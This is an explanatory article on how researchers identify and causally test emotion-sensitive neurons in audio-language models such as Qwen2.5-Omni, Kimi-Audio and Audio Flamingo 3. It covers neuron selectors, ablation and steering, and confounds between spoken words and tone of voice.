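# Ablation and steering as causal tests of emotion-recognition neurons in speech models

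## Emotion recognition in speech models and the neurons under test

Speech emotion recognition is the task of labeling the emotion a speaker expresses in a recording, with labels such as anger, sadness or neutral. The recordings are often only a few seconds long. Researchers score each label against the one human annotators gave the same clip, so the target is the emotion listeners perceive, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

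Specialised classifiers used to recognise emotion in speech. Audio-language models, which are large language models that take sound as well as text as input, now do it as one task among many. A user supplies a recording, asks in ordinary words which emotion the speaker expresses, and gets a written or spoken answer. Some of the neurons, or small numerical units, inside such a model are more active for angry speech than for sad speech, and others show the reverse. A neuron that is more active for angry speech may help the model recognise anger, or its activity may rise with anger without affecting the answer. To find out which, researchers silence the neurons (deactivation, or ablation) or amplify them (steering) while the model runs, then check which emotions it still names correctly.

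Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Imperial College London ran the main experiments on speech in 2026. In January, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, silenced and amplified selected neurons in three open models while the models named emotions. In March, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, studied emotional voice conversion, in which the model repeats a given sentence in a requested emotion. In August, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, returned to recognition and asked whether the same neurons matter across twelve languages. All three studies use the term "emotion-sensitive neuron" for a neuron selected because its activity differs between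 emotions, which does not establish what the neuron does.

### Words and voice

Both the words and the voice in a recording provide evidence about emotion. If a speaker says she is furious, a transcript is enough to identify the emotion. The voice conveys emotion through pitch, intonation, rhythm, loudness and voice quality. In some corpora of acted speech, performers read the same bland sentence, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in several different emotions, so a transcript doesn't help to tell the clips apart. Laughter and sighs can convey emotion without words, and in sarcasm the tone conflicts with the words.

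Audio-language models rely heavily on words to recognize emotion. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions to separate the effects of words and voice. On emotionally neutral sentences, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B named the emotion correctly 34.0% of the time from sound alone, well above the 12.5% expected from uniform guessing. Adding a transcript lowered its accuracy to 19.8%. On clips where words and voice agreed, accuracy was 36.4% from the transcript alone and 36.6% from the sound alone. Because the sound also contains the words, the voice seems to have added almost nothing on these clips.

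Newer evidence supports this. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six models recordings along with text that contradicted the voice, such as cheerful text with an angry tone, and the answers followed the text in 78% of cases on average. They also trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Qwen2-Audio, an older relative of Qwen2.5-Omni, which identified the speaker's gender perfectly at the point where sound enters the language model. Information about the voice can therefore reach the language model and still have little influence on the answer, although gender is probably easier to detect in a voice than emotion. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, scored how far words and voice naturally diverged in clips from three corpora,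 and greater divergence raised the odds of a wrong answer whenever the model received the audio.

This makes emotion neurons harder to identify, because a neuron that is active for angry clips may be responding to the words rather than the voice. On recordings where angry words are spoken in an angry voice, its activity would be the same either way.

### From sound to answer

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is built in the usual way. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the software first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the sound encoder, which the Qwen team initialised from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, then turns the spectrogram into a series of vectors. Each vector covers about 40 milliseconds, so a four-second clip becomes roughly a hundred vectors.

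Next, a small network called the projector (the Qwen team calls it an adapter) maps each sound vector into the space that the language model uses for tokens, or pieces of text. The language model then processes a stretch of sound as a run of extra tokens.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the language decoder then processes the sound and text tokens as a single sequence, with a vector of 3,584 numbers at each position (*Beyond Generative Decoding*, 2026). Each layer of the decoder has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vectors for a question's words can include information from the sound that came before them. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single digit. Qwen2.5-Omni also has a component for producing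 speech, which a written answer does not need.

The other two models in the January study use variations of this design. Kimi-Audio, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, adds continuous Whisper features to a sequence of discrete speech tokens, at 12.5 positions per second (*Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, 2025). Audio Flamingo 3, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, has a Whisper-based encoder, a projector and the text model Qwen-2.5-7B as its decoder (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, *Audio Flamingo 3*, 2025). Goel, Ghosh and colleagues list 36 decoder layers, but Zhao and colleagues, who recorded activity layer by layer, count 28.

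All three decoders began as text-only language models, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a reason for the preference for words. At least two of them, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, started from the same Qwen2.5 family, so a result that holds in both is weaker confirmation than one that holds in two unrelated models. Newer systems have replaced these versions but kept the basic layout. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) still uses an encoder, projector and decoder, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that still has a text-generating decoder and a separate speech component.

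### The gate and the neuron

The neurons in these experiments sit in the feed-forward blocks of the decoder. These blocks follow a design from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The Qwen, LLaMA and PaLM families of language models adopted this design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). An older feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer's version has three matrices because it computes two streams from the input and uses one to scale the other.

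Let x be the vector at one position. The block multiplies x by one matrix to get a vector u and by another to get a vector v. Then

g = SiLU(u)

output = W(g × v)

where × multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and W is the third matrix. SiLU is the function u / (1 + e^(−u)), which the block applies to each coordinate of u. For a large positive u it returns nearly u itself, and for a large negative u it returns nearly zero. The vector g is the gate. Where a coordinate of g is close to zero, the matching coordinate of v hardly gets through.

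Writing out the matrix product makes it plain why researchers treat one coordinate of g as a unit. If w₁ is the first column of W, w₂ the second and so on, then

output = g₁v₁w₁ + g₂v₂w₂ + g₃v₃w₃ + …

Each coordinate of g contributes one term, which pushes the output along a direction that is fixed after training. Setting g₂ to zero removes the second term and leaves the others in the sum unchanged. Multiplying g₂ by 1.5 makes the second term 50% larger. Zhao and colleagues deactivate and steer neurons this way, changing the chosen coordinates of g at every layer that has any and letting the rest of the computation run. The model's weights stay the same.

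In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, a companion study from August, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as a scalar hidden unit inside a model component. They focus on the decoder's feed-forward blocks because these contain many nonlinear units that transform the combined sound and text before the model writes its answer. The March study gives the same formula for these blocks and records each coordinate of g at each position as the activity of one neuron.

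Under this definition, a term's effect depends on v as well as g, and v can be negative. A high gate value therefore indicates how much of the term gets through, but not which way it pushes. Amplifying the gate strengthens the push in whichever direction v sets, and that direction may change from clip to clip. The definition also leaves out much of the model. In the January study, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions do not characterise how emotional cues are spread across attention and the fusion of sound with text. The test also excludes the sound encoder, so if the encoder already largely separates anger from sadness, neurons in the decoder might only be passing the result along.

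### The test bed

The January study tests the three models on three corpora of emotional speech in English. IEMOCAP consists of conversations that actors performed in pairs, and MELD consists of clips from the television series *Friends*. MSP-Podcast contains natural speech from podcasts. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) reports at least five annotators for each MSP-Podcast clip, and *EMO-Debias* (2025) puts version 1.12 of the corpus at 324 hours of speech from 3,513 speakers.

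All three corpora supply anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. The fifth emotion is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in MELD and MSP-Podcast. For each emotion, Zhao and colleagues set aside 200 test clips from IEMOCAP, 200 from MELD and 500 from MSP-Podcast, and they chose their neurons using other clips.

The prompt asks the model to listen to the clip, choose the speaker's emotion from five numbered options, and reply with the number only. The order of the options is randomised for each clip because language models often favour a particular position or number in a multiple-choice list. With a fixed order, this bias would look like skill at recognising whichever emotion was listed there. Shuffling does not correct a bias towards a particular emotion, such as answering "neutral" when uncertain. The model always gives its most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain a change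 after an intervention.

Before any intervention the models were right about half the time, where guessing would give 20%:

| Accuracy without intervention (%) | IEMOCAP | MELD | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.4 | 45.3 | 44.9 |
| Kimi-Audio | 64.6 | 57.4 | 47.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 59.5 | 49.4 | 51.9 |

Kimi-Audio probably leads on the first two corpora because it was trained on them. The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* lists both IEMOCAP and MELD among the data for fine-tuning the model on emotion recognition. It does not list MSP-Podcast, where Kimi-Audio falls behind Audio Flamingo 3. Goel and colleagues also used MELD as a source of Audio Flamingo 3's training questions about long recordings. Some of the neurons that matter on these corpora could therefore reflect what a model learned about the corpus itself.

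The corpora also do little to separate words from voice. Chen and colleagues place all three among those where words and voice broadly agree. Jing and Laban disagree about MELD, where they find that delivery and context convey the emotion more than word choice does. Either way, the test clips mix both kinds of cue, and the studies measure whether the model gets the label right, whichever cue it uses.

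Accuracy in these experiments usually means accuracy on the clips of one emotion, which statisticians call recall. If the model answers "anger" on 120 of the 200 angry clips from MELD, its recall for anger is 60%. Recall for anger depends only on the angry clips, so a model that answered "anger" to every recording would score 100% on anger and 0% on every other emotion. Because every emotion has the same number of test clips, overall accuracy is the average of the five recalls. Zhao and colleagues report that average in the August study as unweighted average recall.

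### The inference from neurons to recognition

Deactivation and steering serve an argument with four premises. For a set of neurons that researchers have chosen for anger, it goes:

1. The neurons fire selectively. They are active more often during angry speech than during speech in other emotions.
2. Silencing them harms the target emotion. The model labels fewer angry clips correctly.
3. Silencing them spares the other emotions. Accuracy on happy, sad or neutral clips stays roughly where it was.
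4. Amplifying them helps the target emotion. The model labels more angry clips correctly.

The conclusion is that these neurons carry the model's recognition of anger.

Neurons can respond to angry speech without helping the model recognize anger, so experimenters ablate them to see whether accuracy on angry clips falls. Damage to almost any important part of a model would lower accuracy on all emotions, so the argument also requires that accuracy on the other emotions stay intact. Experimenters also amplify the neurons to test for the opposite effect, and alter an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control. In the companion study on speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues explicitly count a set of neurons as causally relevant to an emotion when the effects are specific to that emotion and stronger than those of random sets of the same size.

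The premises do not entail the conclusion. Three of them are about recall, the share of clips the model labels correctly, but the conclusion is about how the model arrives at the label. Neurons that made the model more likely to answer "anger" regardless of the recording could produce the losses in premise 2 and the gains in premise 4 without holding any information about the speaker.

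## How candidate neurons are chosen

To find neurons that fire selectively for particular emotions, researchers first run the unaltered model on labeled clips and count how often each neuron is active for each emotion. They then score every neuron with a formula called a selector and take the top scorers for each emotion. Later experiments silence or amplify only these neurons, so a neuron that scores too low is never tested.

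### Counting open gates

Zhao and colleagues first have the model name the emotion in each clip. When the answer matches the label, they record the gate vector g at every decoder layer and every valid token position. Valid positions exclude padding and special markers. In the August study, they also exclude the words of the instruction, so most of the remaining positions are audio.

For one neuron and one emotion e, they compute

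K(e) = the number of valid positions, over all the kept clips of emotion e, at which the neuron's gate is above zero

T(e) = the number of valid positions in those clips

P(e) = K(e) / T(e)

P(e) is the neuron's firing probability for emotion e. Fifty angry clips of four seconds each give about 5,000 sound positions in Qwen2.5-Omni. If a neuron's gate is above zero at 1,500 of them, its firing probability for anger is 0.30. Longer clips have more positions, so they weigh more in the total.

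The count ignores how far above zero the gate is, so a value of 0.01 counts as much as a value of 5. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They looked for neurons specific to one language by running text models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. They also tried scoring neurons by their average activation size, but this separated the languages less cleanly, because silencing the neurons chosen for one language also disturbed others.

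Counting open gates loses information because the SiLU function returns small negative numbers, not zero, for moderately negative inputs, and some neurons rely on these values. A neuron that distinguished anger from sadness by how far below zero its input went would be counted as silent for both. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected about 1% of the neurons in three language models for their unusual input distributions and replaced only the negative inputs to their gates with zero. Accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply.

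A count of how often a neuron's gate input is above zero probably includes most of its large activity. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a neuron's largest contributions in Google's Gemma 3 4B mostly occur while its gate input is above zero. During those contributions, v, whose sign sets the direction of the contribution, is positive about as often as negative.

Averaging over positions also makes neurons that respond to brief cues less likely to be chosen. A sigh of 0.4 seconds fills about ten of the hundred positions in a four-second clip. If a neuron fires only during sighs, and a fifth of the sad clips contain one, its firing probability for sadness is about 0.02, even if it fires throughout every sigh.

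### Four selectors

Each selector turns a neuron's firing probabilities into a score, and each has its own idea of what makes a neuron interesting.

**Activation probability (LAP)** is the firing probability itself:

LAP(e) = P(e)

Ranking neurons by how often they are active during emotion e also favors neurons that are often active during every emotion. A neuron whose gate is open at nearly every position will rank near the top for all of them.

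**Activation probability entropy (LAPE)** measures how unevenly a neuron spreads its firing. It rescales the firing probabilities so that they sum to one, then takes their entropy:

Q(e) = P(e) / (sum of P over all emotions)

LAPE = −(sum over all emotions of Q(e) × log Q(e))

The entropy is highest when a neuron fires equally often for every emotion and zero when it fires for only one, so a low score indicates selectivity. In the March study, Zhao and colleagues first discard neurons whose firing probability never reaches a threshold for any emotion, then keep a pool of those with the lowest entropy. Because entropy does not show which emotion a neuron prefers, they rank the pool by P(e) for each emotion. The threshold excludes nearly silent neurons, which get low entropy trivially, as *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.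 For example, a neuron that fires once for anger and never otherwise has an entropy of zero.

These extra steps can undo much of the selection by entropy. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities, which Tang and colleagues used, at least 5% of neurons pass, and not many more if most neurons fire about equally often for every emotion. At the usual selection rate, the low-entropy pool holds 2.5% of all neurons, so the entropy step might discard only about half of the neurons that passed. The final ranking by P(e) then favors frequent firing again, much as LAP does.

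**Mean activation difference (MAD)** compares a neuron's firing for one emotion with its average over all of them:

MAD(e) = |P(e) − mean of P over all emotions|

The bars mean absolute value, so the score is the same whether the neuron fires unusually often for the emotion or unusually seldom.

**Contrastive activation margin (ConAct)** takes the emotion for which the neuron fires most and subtracts the firing probability of the runner-up:

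ConAct(e) = highest P − second-highest P, if e is the neuron's top emotion

ConAct(e) = 0, otherwise

The March study calls this selector CAS and uses minus infinity in place of zero, which makes no practical difference if enough neurons have a positive margin. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) introduced the selector in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* to find neurons that fire more often for images and questions from particular cultures. In two of their three models, about a tenth of the neurons had firing probabilities whose standard deviation across cultures was larger than the mean. They worried that such a neuron could be far from its mean for many cultures without being specialized for any, so they instead measured the gap between its highest and second-highest firing probabilities.

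Barring ties, each neuron has only one top emotion, so the ConAct lists for different emotions never overlap. The other three selectors can put the same neuron on several lists. But ConAct also passes over neurons that two emotions share. A neuron that fires often for both anger and frustration, and rarely for anything else, has a margin near zero, although it might help greatly to distinguish agitated speech from calm speech.

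### Three neurons, four verdicts

The table gives invented firing probabilities for three neurons, followed by each neuron's score as a candidate for anger. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, so its maximum with four emotions is 1.39.

| Neuron | Anger | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness | LAP | Entropy | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.39 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
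| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

For a single anger neuron, LAP selects A, which is active nearly all the time and barely distinguishes the emotions. ConAct selects C, which fires four times as often for anger as for the emotion with the next-highest rate. MAD selects B because its firing rate for anger (0.10) is 0.35 below its average (0.45), while C's rate for anger (0.40) is 0.25 above its average (0.15).

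The neuron LAPE picks depends on the firing-probability threshold. By entropy alone, it would clearly pick C. A threshold of 0.5, close to the 0.515 that Tang and colleagues obtained for the text model LLaMA-2 70B, excludes C because its firing probability is below 0.5 for every emotion. A and B remain, and if both are in the pool, LAPE picks A because it has the higher firing probability for anger.

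B is an odd entry on a list of anger neurons, because its gate is closed, or nearly so, at 90% of the positions in angry clips. Its inactivity might well help the model recognize anger by indicating that none of the other emotions is present. But setting its gate to zero changes little on angry clips and a good deal more on happy, neutral and sad clips. Multiplying a gate that is nearly zero also does little. An experimenter who silenced only neurons like B could see little effect on angry clips and conclude that the neurons had nothing to do with anger. Real MAD lists must also contain plenty of neurons like C, since MAD and ConAct were the two selectors whose neurons had clearly emotion-specific effects in the January study.

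### How many neurons to take

A selector only ranks neurons, so researchers must also choose how many to keep. The selection rate r is the fraction of all monitored neurons selected for each emotion, and the 2026 emotion studies mostly use 0.5%. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, which is similar in size to the models in the speech experiments. Selecting 0.5% of those would give about 1,760 neurons per emotion.

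Zhao and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together, so the number chosen can vary widely from layer to layer. In the January study, most of the neurons chosen with MAD and ConAct came from the first layer, the early middle layers and a band of later layers, and few came from layers 15 to 18.

The March study, which steered emotional voice conversion, tested selection rates from 0.1% to 1.0%. At 0.1% the effects were weak. At 1.0% they spread to other emotions: amplifying the happiness neurons raised the match rate for sadness by 4.4 percentage points. January's deactivation tests showed the same trade-off, and 0.5% was the compromise. The rate was therefore chosen because it gives clean effects, and it does not measure how many neurons a model uses for anger. It also selects the same number of neurons for every emotion, so if a model has few neurons that are clearly selective for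 neutral speech, the rest of the neutral list consists of weak candidates.

### How many clips to record

The number of usable clips is also a limit. In January the researchers used at most 200 correctly answered clips per emotion for IEMOCAP, because the models had correctly answered only a little over 200 of the remaining happy clips. They used 200 for MELD and, for most models, 1,000 for MSP-Podcast.

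In the August study, on an English and a Mandarin corpus, the effects of intervening leveled off at about 50 clips per emotion, and Zhao and colleagues used 50 from then on. In the March study, the effects were noisy and inconsistent with 10 successful conversions per emotion and clearer with 20 or 50. Using 100 added little to the intended effect but reduced the unintended effects on other emotions.

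In these tests, the effect on the model's output levels off, but this can happen while the list of neurons is still changing. Zhao and colleagues found good evidence for this in the March study, where they chose neurons once from conversions that an automatic emotion classifier had accepted and once from conversions that human listeners had accepted. On average, the two lists shared only about a fifth of their neurons, ranging from 36% for anger to 13% for surprise. This is far more than the 0.5% or so that two random lists of this size would share. Although most of the neurons differed, both lists moved the speech toward the requested emotion, the classifier's list by 4.3 percentage points and the listeners' list by 3.2.

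Some of this turnover may be sampling noise. The August study treats a firing probability as a binomial proportion with variance P(1 − P)/T, which gives a standard error of about 0.006 for P = 0.30 and T = 5,000 positions. This estimate is too low because positions within a clip share a speaker and a sentence, so they are far from independent. Counting each of the 50 clips as a single observation would give a standard error of 0.065, and the true value lies between the two. Taking the top 0.5% of hundreds of thousands of noisy scores also favors neurons that scored high by chance in this sample.

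### Keeping only correct answers

All the emotion studies above discard the clips the model gets wrong, because when a model misclassifies an angry clip as sad, its activity on that clip may resemble its activity on sad speech. Including the clip in the anger statistics would then blur the difference the selector is meant to detect. Tang and colleagues had no such filter, since they ran their model over Wikipedia, where there is no answer to check.

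The filter also lets through clips that the model classified correctly by chance. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.4% on IEMOCAP with five options. If it recognized the emotion in some clips and guessed at random on the rest, it recognized about 35% and guessed another 13% correctly. By this rough estimate, about a quarter of the clips that pass the filter are lucky guesses.

A more serious problem is that the neurons are chosen using only clips the model already classifies correctly. Audio-language models rely heavily on words, so the angry clips they get right may disproportionately be those with angry words. There would then be fewer clips for identifying neurons that respond to an angry tone when the words are neutral, although these are the neurons researchers would most like to find.

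Because the filter keeps only clips that the model classified correctly, it also ensures that the annotated emotion always matches the model's answer. A neuron that tracks anger in the voice can therefore have the same firing probabilities as one that tracks the model's inclination to answer "anger." Distinguishing them would require the discarded clips, such as angry speech the model called sad and sad speech it called angry.

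Emotions that the model rarely recognizes provide the fewest clips for choosing neurons. In the August study, MiniCPM-o-4.5, an open model from the Chinese group OpenBMB, recognized fear in an average of 0.8% of fearful clips across twelve languages. The researchers planned to collect 50 correctly recognized clips per emotion in each of eight languages, but for fear they got 36 in total, with none in Arabic or Polish. The corpora did not cause the shortage, as the Bengali one alone has 1,000 fearful recordings.

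Zhao and colleagues kept these sparse cases, arguing that dropping them would bias the study toward well-recognized emotions and languages. They also cite the plateau as a sign that smaller samples can still be informative. But a plateau beyond 50 clips is not evidence that 36 are enough, especially when those 36 are spread over six languages. The researchers acknowledge that the fear results for this model are less reliable, and base their main claims on anger, happiness and sadness.

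Neutral speech has the opposite problem because almost every clip passes the filter. MiniCPM-o-4.5 labeled 98.8% of neutral clips correctly because it labels nearly everything "neutral", so the clips that pass include some it would have labeled neutral regardless of the audio.

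## Why selective firing does not show what a neuron does

A selector lists neurons that are active more often during angry speech than during other speech. Firing counts alone cannot show that the model uses these "anger neurons" to recognize anger.

### Activity, decoding and use

Researchers can make three claims about a neuron and anger. The weakest is correlation, meaning the neuron's activity differs on average between angry clips and other clips. A stronger claim is decodability, meaning someone who saw only the neuron's activity could pick out angry clips better than by guessing. The strongest is use, meaning the model's answer depends on the neuron's activity when the model runs normally.

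A neuron's activity can be clearly correlated with an emotion and still be nearly useless for decoding it. Suppose a neuron is active at 30% of the positions in the average angry clip and 27% in the average clip of other speech, and these shares vary between clips with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 5,000 clips of each kind, the 3-point difference is ten times its standard error. Yet the best cutoff on this neuron's activity classifies a single clip correctly only 54% of the time (assuming normal distributions), when chance would give 50%. A hundred such neurons, if they varied independently, would together classify 84% of clips correctly. So a group of neurons can reveal an emotion even if none of them looks like an emotion neuron on its own.

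A model also does not necessarily use information that can be decoded from its internal activity. Researchers usually test for decodable information by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. The probe learns its own weights for the activity, and the model may weight it quite differently or ignore it. For example, a probe could read the speaker's gender perfectly from Qwen2-Audio's activity, yet the model's answers followed a false written claim about the speaker. Banerjee and colleagues estimated from gradients that the text contributed about 18 times as much to the answer as the sound did.

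Increasing the sound's activity up to fivefold did not help, and at fivefold the model could hardly do the task. In free-form answers, however, blocking attention in the middle layers from the generated words to the false claim cut the share of answers that followed the text from 100% to 38%. The model could therefore use the information about the voice, although it normally made little use of it.

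Jing and Laban found a similar gap for emotion. They measured the emotional tone of the words and of the voice separately and trained ordinary classifiers on those measurements. Disagreement between the two made the audio-language models more likely to err but, if anything, helped the classifiers. The classifiers had the advantage of being trained on the task, so the comparison does not isolate how the models combine words and voice.

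Because of how the feed-forward block is designed, a neuron can also be active without being used. If v is close to zero on angry clips, almost nothing gets through even when the gate is open. If later layers ignore the direction in which the neuron pushes the output, its contribution never reaches the answer. Conversely, a gate can be equally open for every emotion while v differs greatly between them. The selectors record only g, so they would miss such a neuron even though it carried emotional information.

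### What else varies with emotion

Angry speech differs from other speech in many ways besides emotion, such as often being louder. Suppose a neuron responds only to loudness and has firing probabilities of 0.50 for anger, 0.35 for happiness, 0.20 for neutral speech and 0.10 for sadness. ConAct would give it a margin of 0.15 and put it on the anger list, even though it would respond the same way to happy shouting. ConAct offers some protection, since a neuron that responds equally to anger and happiness has a margin of zero, but that protection fails if the angry clips in a corpus are louder on average than the happy ones.

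The same applies to arousal, or how agitated a speaker sounds, and to whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports that directions in text models' activity associated with emotion overlap substantially with directions for positive or negative sentiment. In a model with half a billion parameters, steering along the sentiment direction changed judgments of movie reviews more than steering along an emotion direction did, at all three strengths tested. A neuron chosen for sadness might likewise track unpleasantness in general.

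A selector can also pick a neuron that responds to a speaker rather than an emotion. IEMOCAP has only ten actors. Suppose one of them supplies 40% of the angry clips but 10% of the clips for every other emotion, and a neuron is active at half the positions when he speaks and at a tenth when anyone else does. Its firing probability would be 0.26 for anger and 0.14 for the other emotions, although it responds only to his voice. Testing on other clips by the same ten actors would not expose the mistake, because he would be in those clips too.

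Recording conditions are harder to rule out. In the August study, Zhao and colleagues split the emotion-related differences in the firing of top-ranked neurons into a part common to all languages and a part specific to particular languages. The common part was 30% in Qwen2.5-Omni and no more than 59% in any model. Some of the remainder may well come from language, since people express anger differently in different languages. But each language came from a single corpus, with its own microphones, actors and annotators, so the calculation cannot separate language from recording conditions. The researchers attribute the remainder to "individual languages or corpora".

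### Separating the words from the voice

Wording is probably the most important of these confounds because audio-language models depend heavily on it. The invented firing probabilities below show the problem for two neurons, one that responds to angry words and one to an angry voice.

| Recording | Word neuron | Voice neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Angry words, angry voice | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Neutral words, neutral voice | 0.10 | 0.10 |
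| Neutral words, angry voice | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Angry words, neutral voice | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In a corpus where words and voice always express the same emotion, a neuron that responds only to words looks identical to one that responds only to voice. Recordings where words and voice disagree tell them apart. The usual control is therefore to record the same sentence in several emotions. A neuron that responds only to words should be equally active in every version, because the words stay the same.

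LISTEN, a benchmark from Chen and colleagues, includes 3,428 questions on emotionally neutral sentences, many from corpora that repeat a sentence in several emotions. In CREMA-D, for example, 91 actors speak the same 12 sentences. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0% on the neutral-sentence questions from sound alone, compared with the 10.9% expected from guessing each answer as often as the model gives it. Another 975 questions use clips with laughter, sighs or breathing but no words. The best models scored 22.7% on these and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.7%, while uniform guessing would score 12.5%. In most of the remaining questions the words and voice agree, but 381 use sarcastic speech, where they conflict. Always choosing the most common label would score 39.0% on the sarcastic clips. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, given both the sound and a transcript, clearly beat that, with 42.6%.

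Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, tested more systematically whether models rely on words or tone of voice. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences, some naming an emotion ("I'm so happy..."), some implying one and some neutral. Three speech synthesizers spoke each sentence in an angry, happy, neutral and sad voice, which made 1,248 clips. The prompt told four audio-language models to judge by tone of voice only and ignore the meaning of the words. Cramér's V measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.08 between the models' answers and the voice, and 0.65 between their answers and the words.

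When a sentence named an emotion, Audio Flamingo 3, one of the models in the January neuron study, answered with that emotion on every clip from one synthesizer. Its answers matched the voice on 25.0% of these clips, the score a model would get by ignoring the voice, because the voice agrees with the words in one version out of four. On neutral sentences, its answers matched the voice 37.5% to 41.3% of the time.

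The synthetic voices did not convey emotion very clearly, which accounts for some of the weak association with voice. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 39.4% to 62.0% of synthetic clips, depending on the synthesizer, and in 70.8% of real recordings. A specialized classifier trained on acoustic data still got about half of the synthetic clips right, so the clips contained evidence of the emotion that the audio-language models barely used.

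In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (March 2026) gave the same set of sentences and voices to seven models, including Audio Flamingo 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They asked an open question about the speaker's tone and had another language model grade the answers. On clips where words and voice disagreed, Audio Flamingo 3 did best with 14.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio 0.4%. Picking one of four emotions at random would score 25%. The models did worse because the words usually pointed to a particular wrong answer, which the models tended to give. When the prompt also described the voice misleadingly, no model scored above 3.4%. Xiong and colleagues made no new emotional recordings, so the doubt about how clear the voices are remains, but their results show the same preference for words in closed commercial models.

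These tests measure answers, not individual neurons. But they make it more likely that a neuron chosen on the January study's corpora, which do not hold sentences fixed across emotions, resembles the word neuron in the table.

Matched sentences rule out the words as the reason a neuron fires, but not loudness, pitch or speaking rate, which all vary with the emotion. Having the same speaker record every version also rules out differences between speakers. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used pairs of this kind and found voice cues that models represented but underused. Corpora with fixed sentences are also narrow. The Toronto Emotional Speech Set consists of two actresses saying "Say the word ..." with a different word each time, so neurons chosen on it might respond to peculiarities of those two voices.

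### The sentiment neuron

The best-known example of a single neuron that seemed to represent a feeling comes from a text model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for whether a review was favorable. They then fitted simple classifiers to the network's 4,096 units and noticed one unit whose value separated positive from negative reviews.

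A single cutoff on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB movie reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units got 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative accordingly, though the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. This evidence went beyond correlation, since the unit's value predicted sentiment in new reviews and changing it altered the output.

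Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked whether the unit was needed. They trained classifiers on the network's activity with all the units, without the sentiment unit, and with the sentiment unit alone:

| Accuracy (%) | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
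| Without the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit never lowered accuracy by as much as a point on any dataset, and it slightly raised accuracy on the Stanford set. Most of 1,000 further classifiers, each trained on 100 randomly chosen units, did better than the sentiment unit alone. One would expect this if many units each carried a little information about sentiment, as in the example of the hundred weak neurons. The sentiment unit is an excellent indicator of sentiment, but the information is also spread widely over units that nobody would have singled out.

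Donnelly and Roegiest left the unit out of a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, which let it put more weight on the other units. They did not silence the unit while the language model was running. Their experiment shows that other units also carry information about sentiment, but the unit could still strongly influence what the network writes, as Radford and colleagues found.

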